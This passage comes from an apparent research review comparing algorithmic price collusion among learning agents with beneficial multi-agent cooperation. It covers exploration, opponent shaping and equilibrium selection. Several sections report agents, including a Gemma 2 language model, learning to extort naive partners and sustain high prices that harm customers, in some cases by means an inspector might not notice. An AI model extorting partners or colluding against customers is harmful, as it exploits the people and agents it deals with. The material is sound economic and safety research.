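Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, doubt that the sellers have learned to punish undercutting. They reproduced the experiment, then forced one seller to raise its price instead of cutting it. The other seller cut its own price, though it could have gained customers by holding it. That looks more like a mechanical return to stable prices than a threat against undercutting. Calvano and colleagues' results for small price cuts partly answer this doubt. After a small forced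 cut, both sellers priced below the level of that cut before recovering, which is odd for a mechanical return but makes sense as a punishment. Under either explanation, undercutting was unprofitable and customers paid the high price.

The most convincing evidence that the high prices were not simply the result of confused learning comes from markets where collusion should be impossible. At a discount factor of 0.35, where punishment hardly matters to the sellers, the profit gain fell to 16%. Even that figure overstates the collusion, because the competitive price was not among the 15 options, and rounding it up to the next one would by itself produce a gain of about 12%. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish, also ended up close to competition. These results fit Nisan and Zerah's theorem, which does not rule out collusion among learners that look ahead.

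Coordination suffered more when the changes came from outside the pair. When another seller entered and left the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting was often profitable. The economists also matched trained sellers with new rivals. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each seller had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

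For these learners, a changing rival delays collusion but doesn't prevent it. The delay is long enough to matter to customers. If prices change every hour, 850,000 rounds take 97 years. However, profits start to rise well before the end, and a firm could do some of the training in a simulation.

### Other learners in the same market

Deng and colleagues found that pairs of sellers using neural networks reached lower profit gains than pairs using Q-learning with a table, despite the worry that more advanced programs would learn to collude faster. Q-learning with a table is slow because each round updates only one entry, whereas a neural network lets a program apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. They tested two neural-network methods. Deep Q-learning (DQN) still estimates the value of each action, but learns from random samples of stored past rounds. Proximal policy optimisation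 (PPO) adjusts the pricing rule directly, in small steps. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two table-based sellers reached a profit gain of about 60%, two DQN sellers about 10%, and two PPO sellers about zero.

Deng and colleagues think nonstationarity partly explains why table-based sellers sustain high prices more easily than DQN does. A table-based seller updates from the latest round, so two of them can settle on a profitable pair of prices once both have stopped changing their behaviour. DQN learns from a mix of recent rounds and older ones in which the rival behaved differently, which makes a high price harder to stabilise. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on its own, and the deep learners ran for only a tenth as many rounds. The difference also shrank in two other markets. In one, where sellers have limited capacity, the gains were roughly 50% for the table-based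 sellers, 30% for DQN and 34% for PPO.

They also let a deep learner compete with a table-based seller that had stopped updating its estimates. The deep learner therefore faced a stationary environment, and it undercut its rival. Its profit gain was mostly above 1, meaning it earned more than a full share of the monopoly profit, while the table-based seller earned about the competitive profit. A rival that stops changing is easier to learn about, but this helps an agent exploit it as much as coordinate with it.

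Grondin and colleagues found something similar between two sellers that were simple learners. When one stopped exploring before the other, the other kept learning and exploited it, and the collusion broke down. Earlier experiments had given both sellers identical settings, which competing firms are unlikely to choose by chance.

They then built sellers that track the rival more closely. A DQN seller that saw the last ten rounds, instead of one, could identify its rival's strategy more easily, and two such sellers settled on collusive prices sooner than two table-based ones. A second design started with 4,000 recorded rounds of an established seller's behaviour, and relied more on new observations whenever its profit dropped. It reached high prices extremely fast against a rival with a fixed strategy. When the rival suddenly cut its price, a version that pursued only its own profit cut its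 own price at once and kept adapting. However, the version that learned to collude had a reward that included a share of the rival's success, so its designers had already decided that it should help the rival, and an inspector would find that decision by reading the code.

The most recent work on speed is Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). Frick used soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network sets prices and another estimates their value. The method learns where to explore instead of experimenting everywhere at the same rate. Some pairs of algorithms learned high prices backed by punishment within 50,000 rounds, which is just under six years at one round per hour.

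"Some pairs" is an important qualification. The mean profit gain was about 30%, less than the 40% that sellers would get by pricing at random. Frick forced sellers to undercut, as Calvano and colleagues had, and found that this was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. The share had been 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little to gain from undercutting, so the share alone is weak evidence that the sellers were learning to punish. The price paths in the successful runs are better evidence, because they show a one-round punishment and a gradual recovery. In the other runs undercutting was profitable, but the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent.

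Frick also mentions that two PPO sellers reached gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds, each charging high prices whatever the other did. Deng and colleagues had found almost no gain with the same method in the same market.

| Learner | Experiment | Rounds | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | Calvano and colleagues | About 850,000 at the grid's midpoint | 70–90% across the grid |
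| Q-learning with a table | Deng and colleagues | 1,000,000 | About 60% |
| DQN | Deng and colleagues | 100,000 | About 10% |
| PPO | Deng and colleagues | 100,000 | About 0% |
| PPO | Frick | About 5,000 | Above 80%, without punishment |
| Soft actor-critic | Frick | 50,000 | About 30% |

Two experiments with the same method and market ended at opposite extremes, so details of the set-up must matter a great deal. It would therefore be rash to conclude that deep learners compete while simple ones collude. A regulator who wants to know how a particular program will behave will probably have to test it.

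### Learning to influence a learner

Independent learners do badly in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they tend to end up in mutual defection. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) identifies two main reasons for this, which are nonstationarity (the other agents keep changing as they learn) and equilibrium selection.

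In the pricing experiments, by contrast, independent learners often colluded. The two fields mostly use different learners, and the outcome seems to depend on the learning method, not on whether the cooperation is harmful. Grondin and colleagues had two table-based Q-learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with no customers to harm, and they learned to cooperate. PPO learners defected in a prisoner's dilemma described below and competed in Deng and colleagues' version of Calvano's market. Frick's PPO sellers are an exception to this pattern.

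One response to nonstationarity is opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its actions change what others learn. A naive learner adjusts its strategy *x* to raise its payoff *V*(*x*, *y*), treating the other player's strategy *y* as fixed. A shaper expects *y* to change by an amount Δ*y*(*x*) that depends on its own strategy, so it tries to raise *V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*(*x*)). Foerster and colleagues published the best-known early method, LOLA, in 2018. It calculates Δ*y* directly, which requires knowing how the other player learns.

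In later methods, the shaper learns from experience. It plays many episodes with the same partner, which updates its strategy after each one, and treats the series as a single long game. As long as the partner's way of learning stays the same, this longer game is stationary, because the partner's changes are a predictable part of the environment. The shaper can then use ordinary reinforcement learning again.

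The learning-aware policy gradients of Meulemans and colleagues are one such method. A policy gradient method makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards, but it is hard to decide which rewards an action led to. The naive partner learns from a batch of parallel games, so an action in one game slightly changes the partner's behaviour in all of them from the next episode on. The new method so credits the action with rewards from the rest of the current episode in its own game and from later episodes in every game. Earlier methods gave too much weight to the current episode, and their agents mostly defected in the same tests.

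The shapers first learned extortion. An extortionate strategy rewards the other player for cooperating but keeps most of the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, suppose the extorter always defects after the other player defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after the other player cooperates. The other player then averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round by always cooperating, 1.7 by alternating, and 1 by always defecting. A patient learner will therefore always cooperate, and the extorter will average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8.

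Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers extorted naive learners in this way, but when two extorters met, they became cooperative because each succeeded in making cooperation the other's best option. In mixed groups, the shapers learned to cooperate with one another while still extorting the naive learners. Groups of only shapers stayed in mutual defection. With no naive learners to observe, the shapers could not find out how their actions affect what others learn, and they faced a nonstationary problem again.

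The same pattern appeared in a more complicated game about a shared resource. Two players collect apples, which grow faster if someone cleans a nearby river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. Shapers got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. When shapers played each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly, froze each other less, and collected more apples than agents trained with earlier methods.

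Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that agents can learn all this without any special method for shaping. They trained neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. Nobody told the networks whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from the moves and adapt during the game. Adapting made them open to extortion, because a player that adapts to its opponent can be influenced by it. The networks learned to extort each other, and the mutual pressure led to cooperation.

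Removing the fixed strategies from training brought back mutual defection, and so did telling the networks who their opponent was, which meant they no longer had to work that out. Weis and colleagues point out that the large models behind today's AI agents also adapt to what they see in a conversation and train on very varied material. They suggest that cooperation could emerge among such models through standard training.

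Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had already tried shaping with a language model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Two naive copies trained with PPO ended in mutual defection, earning 1 point each per round. When one copy was a shaper, it earned 3.96 points per round and its partner earned 0.10. The partner would have earned much more by always defecting, so this goes beyond the extortion in the example above, where cooperating is the victim's best reply.

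In a stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Nine in ten naive pairs settled on hunting hares, for an average of 1.30 points each. With a shaper, all pairs hunted the stag and both players earned 3.96. The researchers also changed the shaper's reward in the prisoner's dilemma to value mutual cooperation most. Its partner's reward stayed the same, but the pair now cooperated, and the partner earned 2.86 points instead of 1. A shaper rewarded with the sum of both players' points did worse, cooperating while its partner defected. That outcome was less fair than it could have been, and presumably the shaper also had less influence over its partner than it could have had.

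### Would the same methods help a cartel?

The symmetry argument covers shapers too, because they learn only from their own rewards and their partners' moves. Two sellers in a prisoner's dilemma could extort each other into high prices just as two fleets could extort each other into limiting their catch. The experiments with shapers used small games, not markets, so it is unclear how well this would work with many prices and uncertain demand. But a firm that trained its pricing agent against many different simulated rivals, simply to make it robust, would be using much the same method as Weis and colleagues.

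This complicates some of the advice to regulators. Deng and colleagues suggest that a diversity of pricing algorithms may protect customers, since different deep learners tend to disrupt each other's high prices. Their evidence is mixed, because in one arrangement a DQN seller drifted toward the monopoly price while its PPO rival undercut it. Diversity had the opposite effect in the cooperation experiments, but the findings are compatible because those experiments varied the partners each program trained with, not the mix of programs in a market. A regulator that encouraged a mix of algorithms in the market might still cause firms to train their own algorithms with diverse partners.

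Extortion is also a problem for anyone who hopes to spread these methods for good purposes. In the extortion example above, the victim cooperates in every round and the extorter in 60% of them. If each high price again costs customers 3, they lose 4.8 per round, compared with 6 under full collusion. In the equivalent fishing case, where each limited catch brings the villages 3, they gain 4.8 instead of 6. Outsiders would hardly notice the difference, and anyone who judged the fleets only by the state of the lake would call this a success, even though the victim gets 1.8 instead of 3.

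Beneficial and harmful coordination differ most clearly in who may train the agents together. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers can avoid nonstationarity by training all the agents centrally and sharing information among them. This is expensive, and it does not work for agents that different developers build separately. A company can openly train its own software agents this way to work as a team, but competing sellers cannot easily do the same. Grondin and colleagues cite a 2024 brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission says that existing rules already cover rivals that use the same pretrained algorithm or agree on its settings.

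That advantage comes from having a single developer, so not all beneficial cooperation has it. Two fleets with software from different suppliers must each adapt to an agent that keeps changing, just as two sellers must. Sellers could also gain the advantage by sharing a supplier. Deng and colleagues point out that many sellers on Amazon and eBay buy their pricing software from third parties, and that a supplier with several competing customers could train their programs together without the sellers communicating.

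## Does random exploration hinder both kinds of coordination?

A supplier that trains several sellers' programs also has to decide how much they explore. If the programs explore too little, they may never try the profitable joint behaviour, and if they explore too much, they keep disrupting it for one another.

### How exploration adds up in a group

Suppose that *n* agents explore independently, each picking its action at random with probability ε. The probability that at least one of them explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Lyu and Amato (2020) give this formula in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for teams whose members learn separately. Each member has to judge its own actions by results that partly reflect its teammates' random actions.

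The table uses ε = 0.1. The last column assumes only two actions, so a random pick is the worse-looking one half the time.

| Agents | At least one explores | All try the worse-looking action at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% of rounds | 1 round in 400 |
| 10 | 65% of rounds | 1 round in about 10 trillion |
| 20 | 88% of rounds | Practically never |

Two sellers therefore get through 81% of rounds without random exploration by either one, and they find the joint high price by chance fairly often. With twenty agents, only 12% of rounds are free of exploration. To reach 81%, each of the twenty would have to cut its exploration rate to about 1%, which would make a joint discovery even less likely.

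Random exploration hinders large groups more than small ones, whatever they are trying to do. This is a particular problem for beneficial cooperation, which can involve many more participants than collusion. A lake may have twenty fleets and a road network thousands of cars, while economists expect tacit collusion mainly in markets with few sellers. A cartel of twenty sellers would have at least as much trouble as twenty fleets, because one seller that undercuts the rest on an identical product can take all the customers, while one fleet that overfishes for a week hardly changes the lake.

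Group size matters most when everyone has to take part. Suppose that catching a stag requires every hunter, and that each hunter goes after hares in 5% of rounds because of exploration. In a pair, hunting stag then yields 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 on average, still more than the 3 from hunting hares. In a group of seven, the other six all hunt stag with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.735, so hunting stag yields only 2.94 and each hunter does better to hunt hares. Exploration alone causes this failure, since each hunter would still do best by hunting stag if the others always did.

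One remedy from research on cooperative teams is hysteretic Q-learning, which Lyu and Amato describe. An agent uses a high learning rate when a result is better than expected and a low one when it is worse, since a bad result may only mean that a teammate was experimenting. With rates of 0.1 and 0.01, a hunter in the group of seven would value the stag at about 3.9 on average and keep hunting it. But because the agent gives bad results less weight, it can mistake a lucky result for successful teamwork.

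The remedy helps a cartel much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's highest payoff is the 5 it gets for defecting against a cooperator, so a learner that considers only the current round and discounts low payoffs will defect. The remedy therefore helps agents with a common interest, but not the sellers or the fleets.

### Do high prices come from exploration that fades?

Critics of Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment argue that the high prices came from the way exploration faded, and that the sellers never learned to collude.

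Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a few trading programs that use batteries to buy and sell electricity. The programs received only past market prices and their own payoffs, yet their behavior soon looked collusive. Abada and Lambin suggest that the cause could be poor exploration, not excessive sophistication, and that a regulator could correct it by intervening while the programs learn.

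Lambin (2024) explains in *Less than meets the eye* that each seller forms its first estimates while its rival is also experimenting, so the estimates reflect a market in which the rival sets prices at random. These estimates persist after both sellers stop experimenting, even though the rival no longer prices at random.

This can happen in the simple market used to illustrate Nisan and Zerah's theorem, where sellers charge between 1 and 5 in steps of a half and the competitive price is 2. Against a rival that picks its price at random, a price of 2 earns 1.35 on average, 2.5 earns 1.47, and 3 earns 1.50, the most of any price. Both sellers therefore charge 3 when they stop experimenting. Each then earns 1.50, which matches its estimate. Cutting the price to 2.5 would now earn 1.56, but both sellers still estimate that it earns 1.47 and no longer try it. The price stays at 3, although neither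 seller has threatened the other or remembers the last round.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had shown that sellers with no memory can end up with high prices. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) agreed that this could not be real collusion, since a seller with no memory cannot punish anyone. They attributed the high prices to the way the sellers explored. Each seller started with unrealistically high estimates of what every price would earn and always chose the price with the highest estimate, so it tried a new price only when the last one earned less than expected. When Calvano and colleagues used random exploration instead, sellers with no memory almost always settled on the lowest price above cost. Sellers that remembered the last round also competed unless they were patient, in which case they charged high prices.

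Lambin disputes this. He reproduced the market of the 2020 experiment and found that sellers with no memory also reached high prices. Differences between the markets may explain some of the disagreement. In the 2021 reply, the cheaper seller takes every customer, so a profitable price cut is easy to find, whereas in the older market a small cut gains only a little. But Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly competitive prices for sellers with no memory in the older market too, so how exploration fades probably also matters.

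Lambin's mechanism seems sound, and it must account for some of the high prices that economists have reported. It does not easily explain why impatient sellers charged much lower prices. The dispute matters for regulators, because an inspector who searches a program for punishments would find nothing wrong with the two sellers in the example. It matters less for the comparison with beneficial cooperation, because two fleets that learned side by side could make the same lucky mistake and never discover that overfishing is profitable.

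### Estimates that move together

This kind of mistake can also happen when exploration doesn't fade. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that two Q-learning programs can cooperate much of the time even if they explore at a constant rate and have no memory of earlier rounds.

In their game, each of two players has two dollars to keep or invest in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With *g* = 1.8, each player gets 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.8 and the other player 3.8. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

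Suppose both programs prefer to invest. Occasionally one tries keeping its money, earns 3.8, and raises its estimate for keeping. Eventually that estimate exceeds its estimate for investing, and the program switches. Its partner then earns only 1.8 by investing, so the partner soon switches too. Both now keep their money in nearly every round, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly. Their estimates for investing hardly change because they rarely invest, so those estimates still reflect the time when both were investing. Once the estimates for keeping drop below those for investing, both programs return to investing almost simultaneously, and the cycle repeats.

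Neither program invests alone for long enough to learn how bad the payoff is. The programs experiment independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each one's payoffs depend on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither program threatens the other or rewards it for good behaviour.

More exploration breaks the coupling, because the programs then update both estimates often enough to notice the mistake. For two programs that start with the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that cooperation cannot last if the exploration rate is at least

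1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*).

The threshold is about 18% for *g* = 1.2 and 67% for *g* = 1.8. Below it, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. The programs may still end up keeping their money, but if they couple, they invest at least half the time. Researchers typically set exploration at 10% or less, which is far too low to prevent cooperation where it is lucrative.

An easier remedy is to have the program work out after each round what the other action would have earned. It can then update both estimates at the same speed, and Banchio and Mantegazza prove that it will learn to keep its money. This agrees with Nisan and Zerah's result about learners that drop losing actions. A seller with a good model of its customers would therefore compete, as the customers want, but a fishing fleet with an equally good model of the lake would overfish.

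Coupled programs are also easy to exploit. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov began with two simple Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma, then found in simulations that some more sophisticated programs exploit programs that only seem to collude. They conclude that better algorithms may sometimes reduce the problem.

The coupling also depends on timing. In most pricing experiments, both sellers change their prices at the same moment or take turns, which few shops do. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let each seller update at random times. They varied the probability *q* that when one seller updated, the other did so at the same moment, from 0 to 1.

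For sellers with no memory, collusion declined as *q* fell, and at *q* = 0 prices were about as low as under competition. If one seller tries the high price again while both are in a low-price phase, its rival has not updated yet and still undercuts it, so the attempt fails. Conjeaud and colleagues checked this explanation by training two sellers with simultaneous updates for 100,000 rounds and then separating the updates. After the change, the phases of joint high prices stopped and the sellers mostly undercut each other.

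They also found that increasing exploration from a low level weakened the collusion, but increasing it further raised profits again, simply because sellers that often choose at random often choose high prices.

Sellers with memory were harder to disrupt, depending on what they could observe. When each saw its rival's current price, profits stayed high and punishments persisted even if the sellers never updated together. When each saw only the rival's average price since its own last update, collusion at low *q* was barely higher than among programs that play at random. A platform that wants to protect shoppers might therefore show sellers average prices instead of current ones.

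Conjeaud and colleagues connect their results to petrol pricing in Western Australia and Germany. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, and most research links the rule to higher prices. Germany made petrol prices more transparent without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition improved. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two markets differ in many other ways and the Australian rule long predates learning algorithms.

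Timing could make coordination easier for the fleets than for the sellers, because coupling requires everyone to act at the same time. Fleets can all set their catch at the start of a season, while online shops change prices whenever stock or demand changes. But the same timing could also help harmful coordination, since bidders in a repeated auction act at the same time and their coordination harms the people running the auction.

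### When exploration never stops

Programs in real markets have good reason to keep exploring, since customers and rivals change. But programs that keep exploring never settle on one strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore ask what share of the time two programs cooperate, rather than which strategy they end up with. This measure is more useful for customers, because the harm depends on how long a high price lasts as well as on how high it is.

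Their two Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma, remember one round, and explore and learn at constant rates. A strategy has to specify a move for each of the four possible results of the last round, so there are 16 strategies. When both players use the same one, only three can be equilibria:

- always defect;
- grim trigger, which with such a short memory means cooperating only if both cooperated in the last round;
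- Pavlov, the strategy from Bertrand and colleagues' proof, also known as win-stay, lose-shift.

Only Pavlov keeps cooperation going when the players explore. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, each player makes an unintended move in 5% of rounds. If both play grim trigger, the chance that at least one defects by accident and ends cooperation is nearly 10% per round. Cooperation resumes only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a probability of 0.25%. In the long run, both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds. Two Pavlov players both cooperate in about 82% of rounds, because Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round. Grim trigger was practically absent in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations.

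The contest is therefore between Pavlov and permanent defection. Both players leave an equilibrium when chance results reverse the order of their estimates, so that a worse action looks better. This is likelier when the gap between the two estimates is small. Meylahn and Schäfer compare the smallest gap under each strategy and predict that cooperation will dominate when the discount factor δ exceeds

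2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]).

If T = 10, R = 8, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.43 without exploration. It rises to 0.54 at ε = 0.1, to 0.71 at ε = 0.2 and to 0.96 at ε = 0.3, where only extremely patient players would still cooperate. With the sellers' and fleets' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is above 1 at every exploration rate, so the formula predicts that defection will dominate. More exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain, but a modest amount does not prevent it when the payoff for cooperating is high.

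To test the formula, Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten starting points per combination and 200 million rounds per run. They scored its predictions with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. A rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5, and the formula generally scored between 0.85 and 0.95. It did best, at about 0.95, when predicting whether mutual defection would take up most of the time, but scored only 0.6 to 0.7 when predicting whether both players would cooperate in at least half the rounds. Near the threshold, one player often defected while the other cooperated, and the two took each role about equally often. The formula therefore shows where permanent defection ends, which is not exactly where mutual cooperation becomes the usual outcome.

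At least for this game, these results weaken the criticism that seemingly collusive behaviour depends on exploration that fades. Meylahn and Schäfer still decline to call the behaviour algorithmic collusion, because nobody has shown that firms would want to use such programs.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that randomness can even help cooperation. They studied a close relative of Q-learning in the same game, with the same memory and constant exploration. When they removed chance from learning, so that each program updated on the exact average result of its strategy, 40% to 50% of the starting points at best led to Pavlov. When the programs learned from limited samples of actual play, as real ones must, the share rose above 80%.

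Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that pairs of programs gradually collect at Pavlov because it is the most stable of the three equilibria, so chance fluctuations push pairs out of it less often than out of the other two. These fluctuations arise because the programs learn from small samples, and exploration is only one source of them. Exploration had to be moderate, since the programs cooperated little at ε = 0.3 and took longer to learn to cooperate at ε = 0.03. Learning was slow in any case. Programs that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and those that updated after batches of a few thousand rounds needed about 100,000.

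### The same game under two names

Meylahn worked on both papers, which study the same game. The earlier paper's title refers to promoting cooperation, while the later paper describes the stability of Pavlov as "the robustness of algorithmic cartels". Barfuss and Meylahn recommend their findings both to designers of cooperative programs and to regulators of collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza use the word "collusion" even for investing in a shared pool, in a game that has no customers and is a textbook model of paying for something that benefits everyone.

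*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning sellers in its pricing experiments, which used a stylised market, also learned win-stay, lose-shift. An economist would count this as evidence of a danger, while a cooperation researcher would count it as progress. Neither is wrong, and because both fields study how the same behaviour arises, they could save some work by using each other's results.

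In a game with given payoffs, then, exploration hinders harmful and beneficial coordination equally, because the thresholds depend on payoffs, exploration rates and patience, not on effects on outsiders. In practice, the two kinds of coordination differ in who chooses the exploration rate.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats that choice as a game between two designers. Each picks a fixed learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor for a pricing program, and earns the program's average profit over 40,000 rounds, including those in which the program is still learning. The researchers simulated each of the million pairs of settings 40 times. When each designer chose the best settings against the other's, prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. The highly collusive outcomes required settings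 that the designers would have had to choose together.

This result covers one market with seven possible prices, and designers who care more about profits after training might choose differently. If it holds more widely, exploration hinders rival sellers more than the thresholds suggest, because they cannot openly agree on their settings. In most places, two fleets with software from different suppliers could openly agree on theirs.

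## When several stable outcomes exist, which one do agents reach?

Two fleets that agree on every software setting can still end up overfishing, because a game can have several stable outcomes, and agreeing on settings does not mean agreeing on an outcome. In some games, the outcomes are equally good and the agents fail only if they choose different ones, as when some drivers keep left and others keep right. In other games, such as the stag hunt, one outcome is better for everybody but another is safer for each player, and the agents may settle for the safer one.

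### Equally good outcomes

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) tested a simple version of the driving problem. Two Q-learning programs each choose between two actions, and both earn 10 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Against a partner that chooses at random, either action earns 5 on average, so a program has no reason to prefer one. But once both programs start to favour whichever action has earned more so far, a small accidental lead grows. If one program happens to choose the first action slightly more often, its partner earns slightly more from that action and starts choosing it more often too. The pairs coordinated quickly, and about half settled on each action.

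Agents that learn together therefore solve this problem fairly well. Agents that learned separately still face it, because a program from a pair that settled on the first action will fail to coordinate with one from a pair that settled on the second. Calvano and colleagues' trained sellers had the same trouble when they were paired with new rivals.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier also devised the climbing game, in which programs drift away from the best outcome even though their interests don't conflict. Each cell of the table gives the payoff both players receive.

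| | Column player: A | Column player: B | Column player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row player: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both players to choose A. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, because in either case a player who switches alone earns less.

At first both programs explore a great deal, so each faces a partner that chooses almost at random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate what the row player's actions earn on average against such a partner:

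- A earns (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33.
- B earns (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67.
- C earns (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67.

The same calculation for the column player gives −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both programs therefore learn to choose C, although A could earn them 11.

The two programs don't keep playing C. As exploration fades, the row player faces C in almost every round, and against C it earns 6 from B but only 5 from C. Switching to B raises its average payoff once the partner picks at random in fewer than 12% of rounds. Above that rate, the occasional −30 outweighs the extra 1. After the row player switches, the column player faces B in almost every round and also switches to B, which earns it 7 instead of 6. Neither then moves to A, because a program that tried A would earn −30 until its partner followed. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence in their simulations.

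Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium shadowed if a player who switches away from it while the others stay put can earn less than the lowest payoff anyone could get by doing the same from some other joint choice. In the climbing game, a player who switches away from either equilibrium can earn −30, while a player who switches away when both have chosen C never earns less than 0, so the joint choice of C shadows both equilibria. This leads to a learning failure called relative overgeneralisation. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) explain in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that programs settle on a worse equilibrium because they judge each action by how well it does with arbitrary choices by the partner, rather than with the right one.

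Claus and Boutilier argue that Q-learning agents will almost surely reach an equilibrium, as long as they keep trying every action while gradually exploring less. That equilibrium may not be the best one. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of the climbing game with carefully tuned exploration, and ordinary Q-learning reached the best outcome in only 16% of them.

A more optimistic program can do better. If it rates each action by the highest payoff that action has ever produced, it ranks A first, at 11. Matignon and colleagues found that such a method succeeded in every trial. But when they made the joint choice of B yield 14 or 0 at random, which still averages 7, its success rate fell to 7% because it ranked B's lucky 14 above A's reliable 11. Another method gives less weight to an action's best result the less often that result recurs. It succeeded in every trial of both versions,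 and in 58% of trials when every payoff was random.

### Risk dominance

For games with two players and two actions, economists have a simpler measure of safety, called risk dominance. In a symmetric game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives both players more than the other one does. In the stag hunt from the start of this report, against a partner equally likely to hunt either animal, hunting the stag earns an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and hunting hares earns 3. Hunting hares is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium. Hunting the stag is the payoff-dominant one, because both players earn more when they both hunt the stag than when they both hunt hares.

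Noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the payoff-dominant one. For this reason, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists as mistaken the belief that agents who experiment a little will eventually find the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Log-linear learning, a standard model of noisy choice, shows how this happens. One player at a time reconsiders, observes what the partner is doing, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/τ), where τ measures the noise. With τ = 0.5, a hunter whose partner hunts the stag switches to hares 12% of the time, because switching lowers the hunter's payoff by only 1. A hunter whose partner hunts hares switches to the stag only 0.25% of the time, because that switch lowers the payoff by 3. In the long run, the pair spends about 98% of its time hunting hares and 2% hunting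 the stag together. As the noise shrinks, the share of time spent hunting hares approaches 100%.

This result holds for symmetric games with two players, two actions and two such equilibria, if the players respond to each other's current behaviour and a little noise always remains. With more actions, players who look ahead, or a different pattern of mistakes, the outcome can be different. Players can also take a very long time to reach the predicted outcome. At τ = 0.1, a hunter whose partner is hunting the stag gives up the stag only about once in 22,000 reconsiderations, so a pair that starts with the stag may stay with it for a long time. If the noise disappears, as it does in many Q-learning experiments, the pair can remain at either equilibrium.

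Noise favours the outcome that is hardest to leave by mistake, and that outcome can be cooperative. In Meylahn and Schäfer's repeated prisoner's dilemma, it was mutual cooperation under the Pavlov strategy, provided that the reward for cooperating was high enough.

### Q-learners compared with people

Risk dominance also applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma if each player chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection. Grim trigger is risk-dominant when

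δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With the sellers' and fleets' payoffs, the threshold is 0.6. Grim trigger is already an equilibrium at 0.5, so between 0.5 and 0.6 cooperation is possible but risky.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learners with people in games on both sides of this threshold. They fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied the reward for mutual cooperation, R, and the discount factor, δ, to create twelve games. For each game, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners that remembered only the previous round, then measured how often the trained programs cooperated over another 1,000 rounds. The human results came from earlier laboratory experiments and from 240 new participants.

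The table gives six of the twelve games, starting with the riskiest. "Confidence needed" is the minimum probability a player must assign to the partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be worth playing. In the column for more exploration, each program tried each entry in its own table about 1,000 times on average through random choices alone, instead of 20.

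| R | δ | Confidence needed | Q-learners cooperate | With more exploration | People cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 81% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 38% | 3% | 0% | 45% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 27% | 0.4% | 0% | 60% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 9% | 39% | 20% | 80% |
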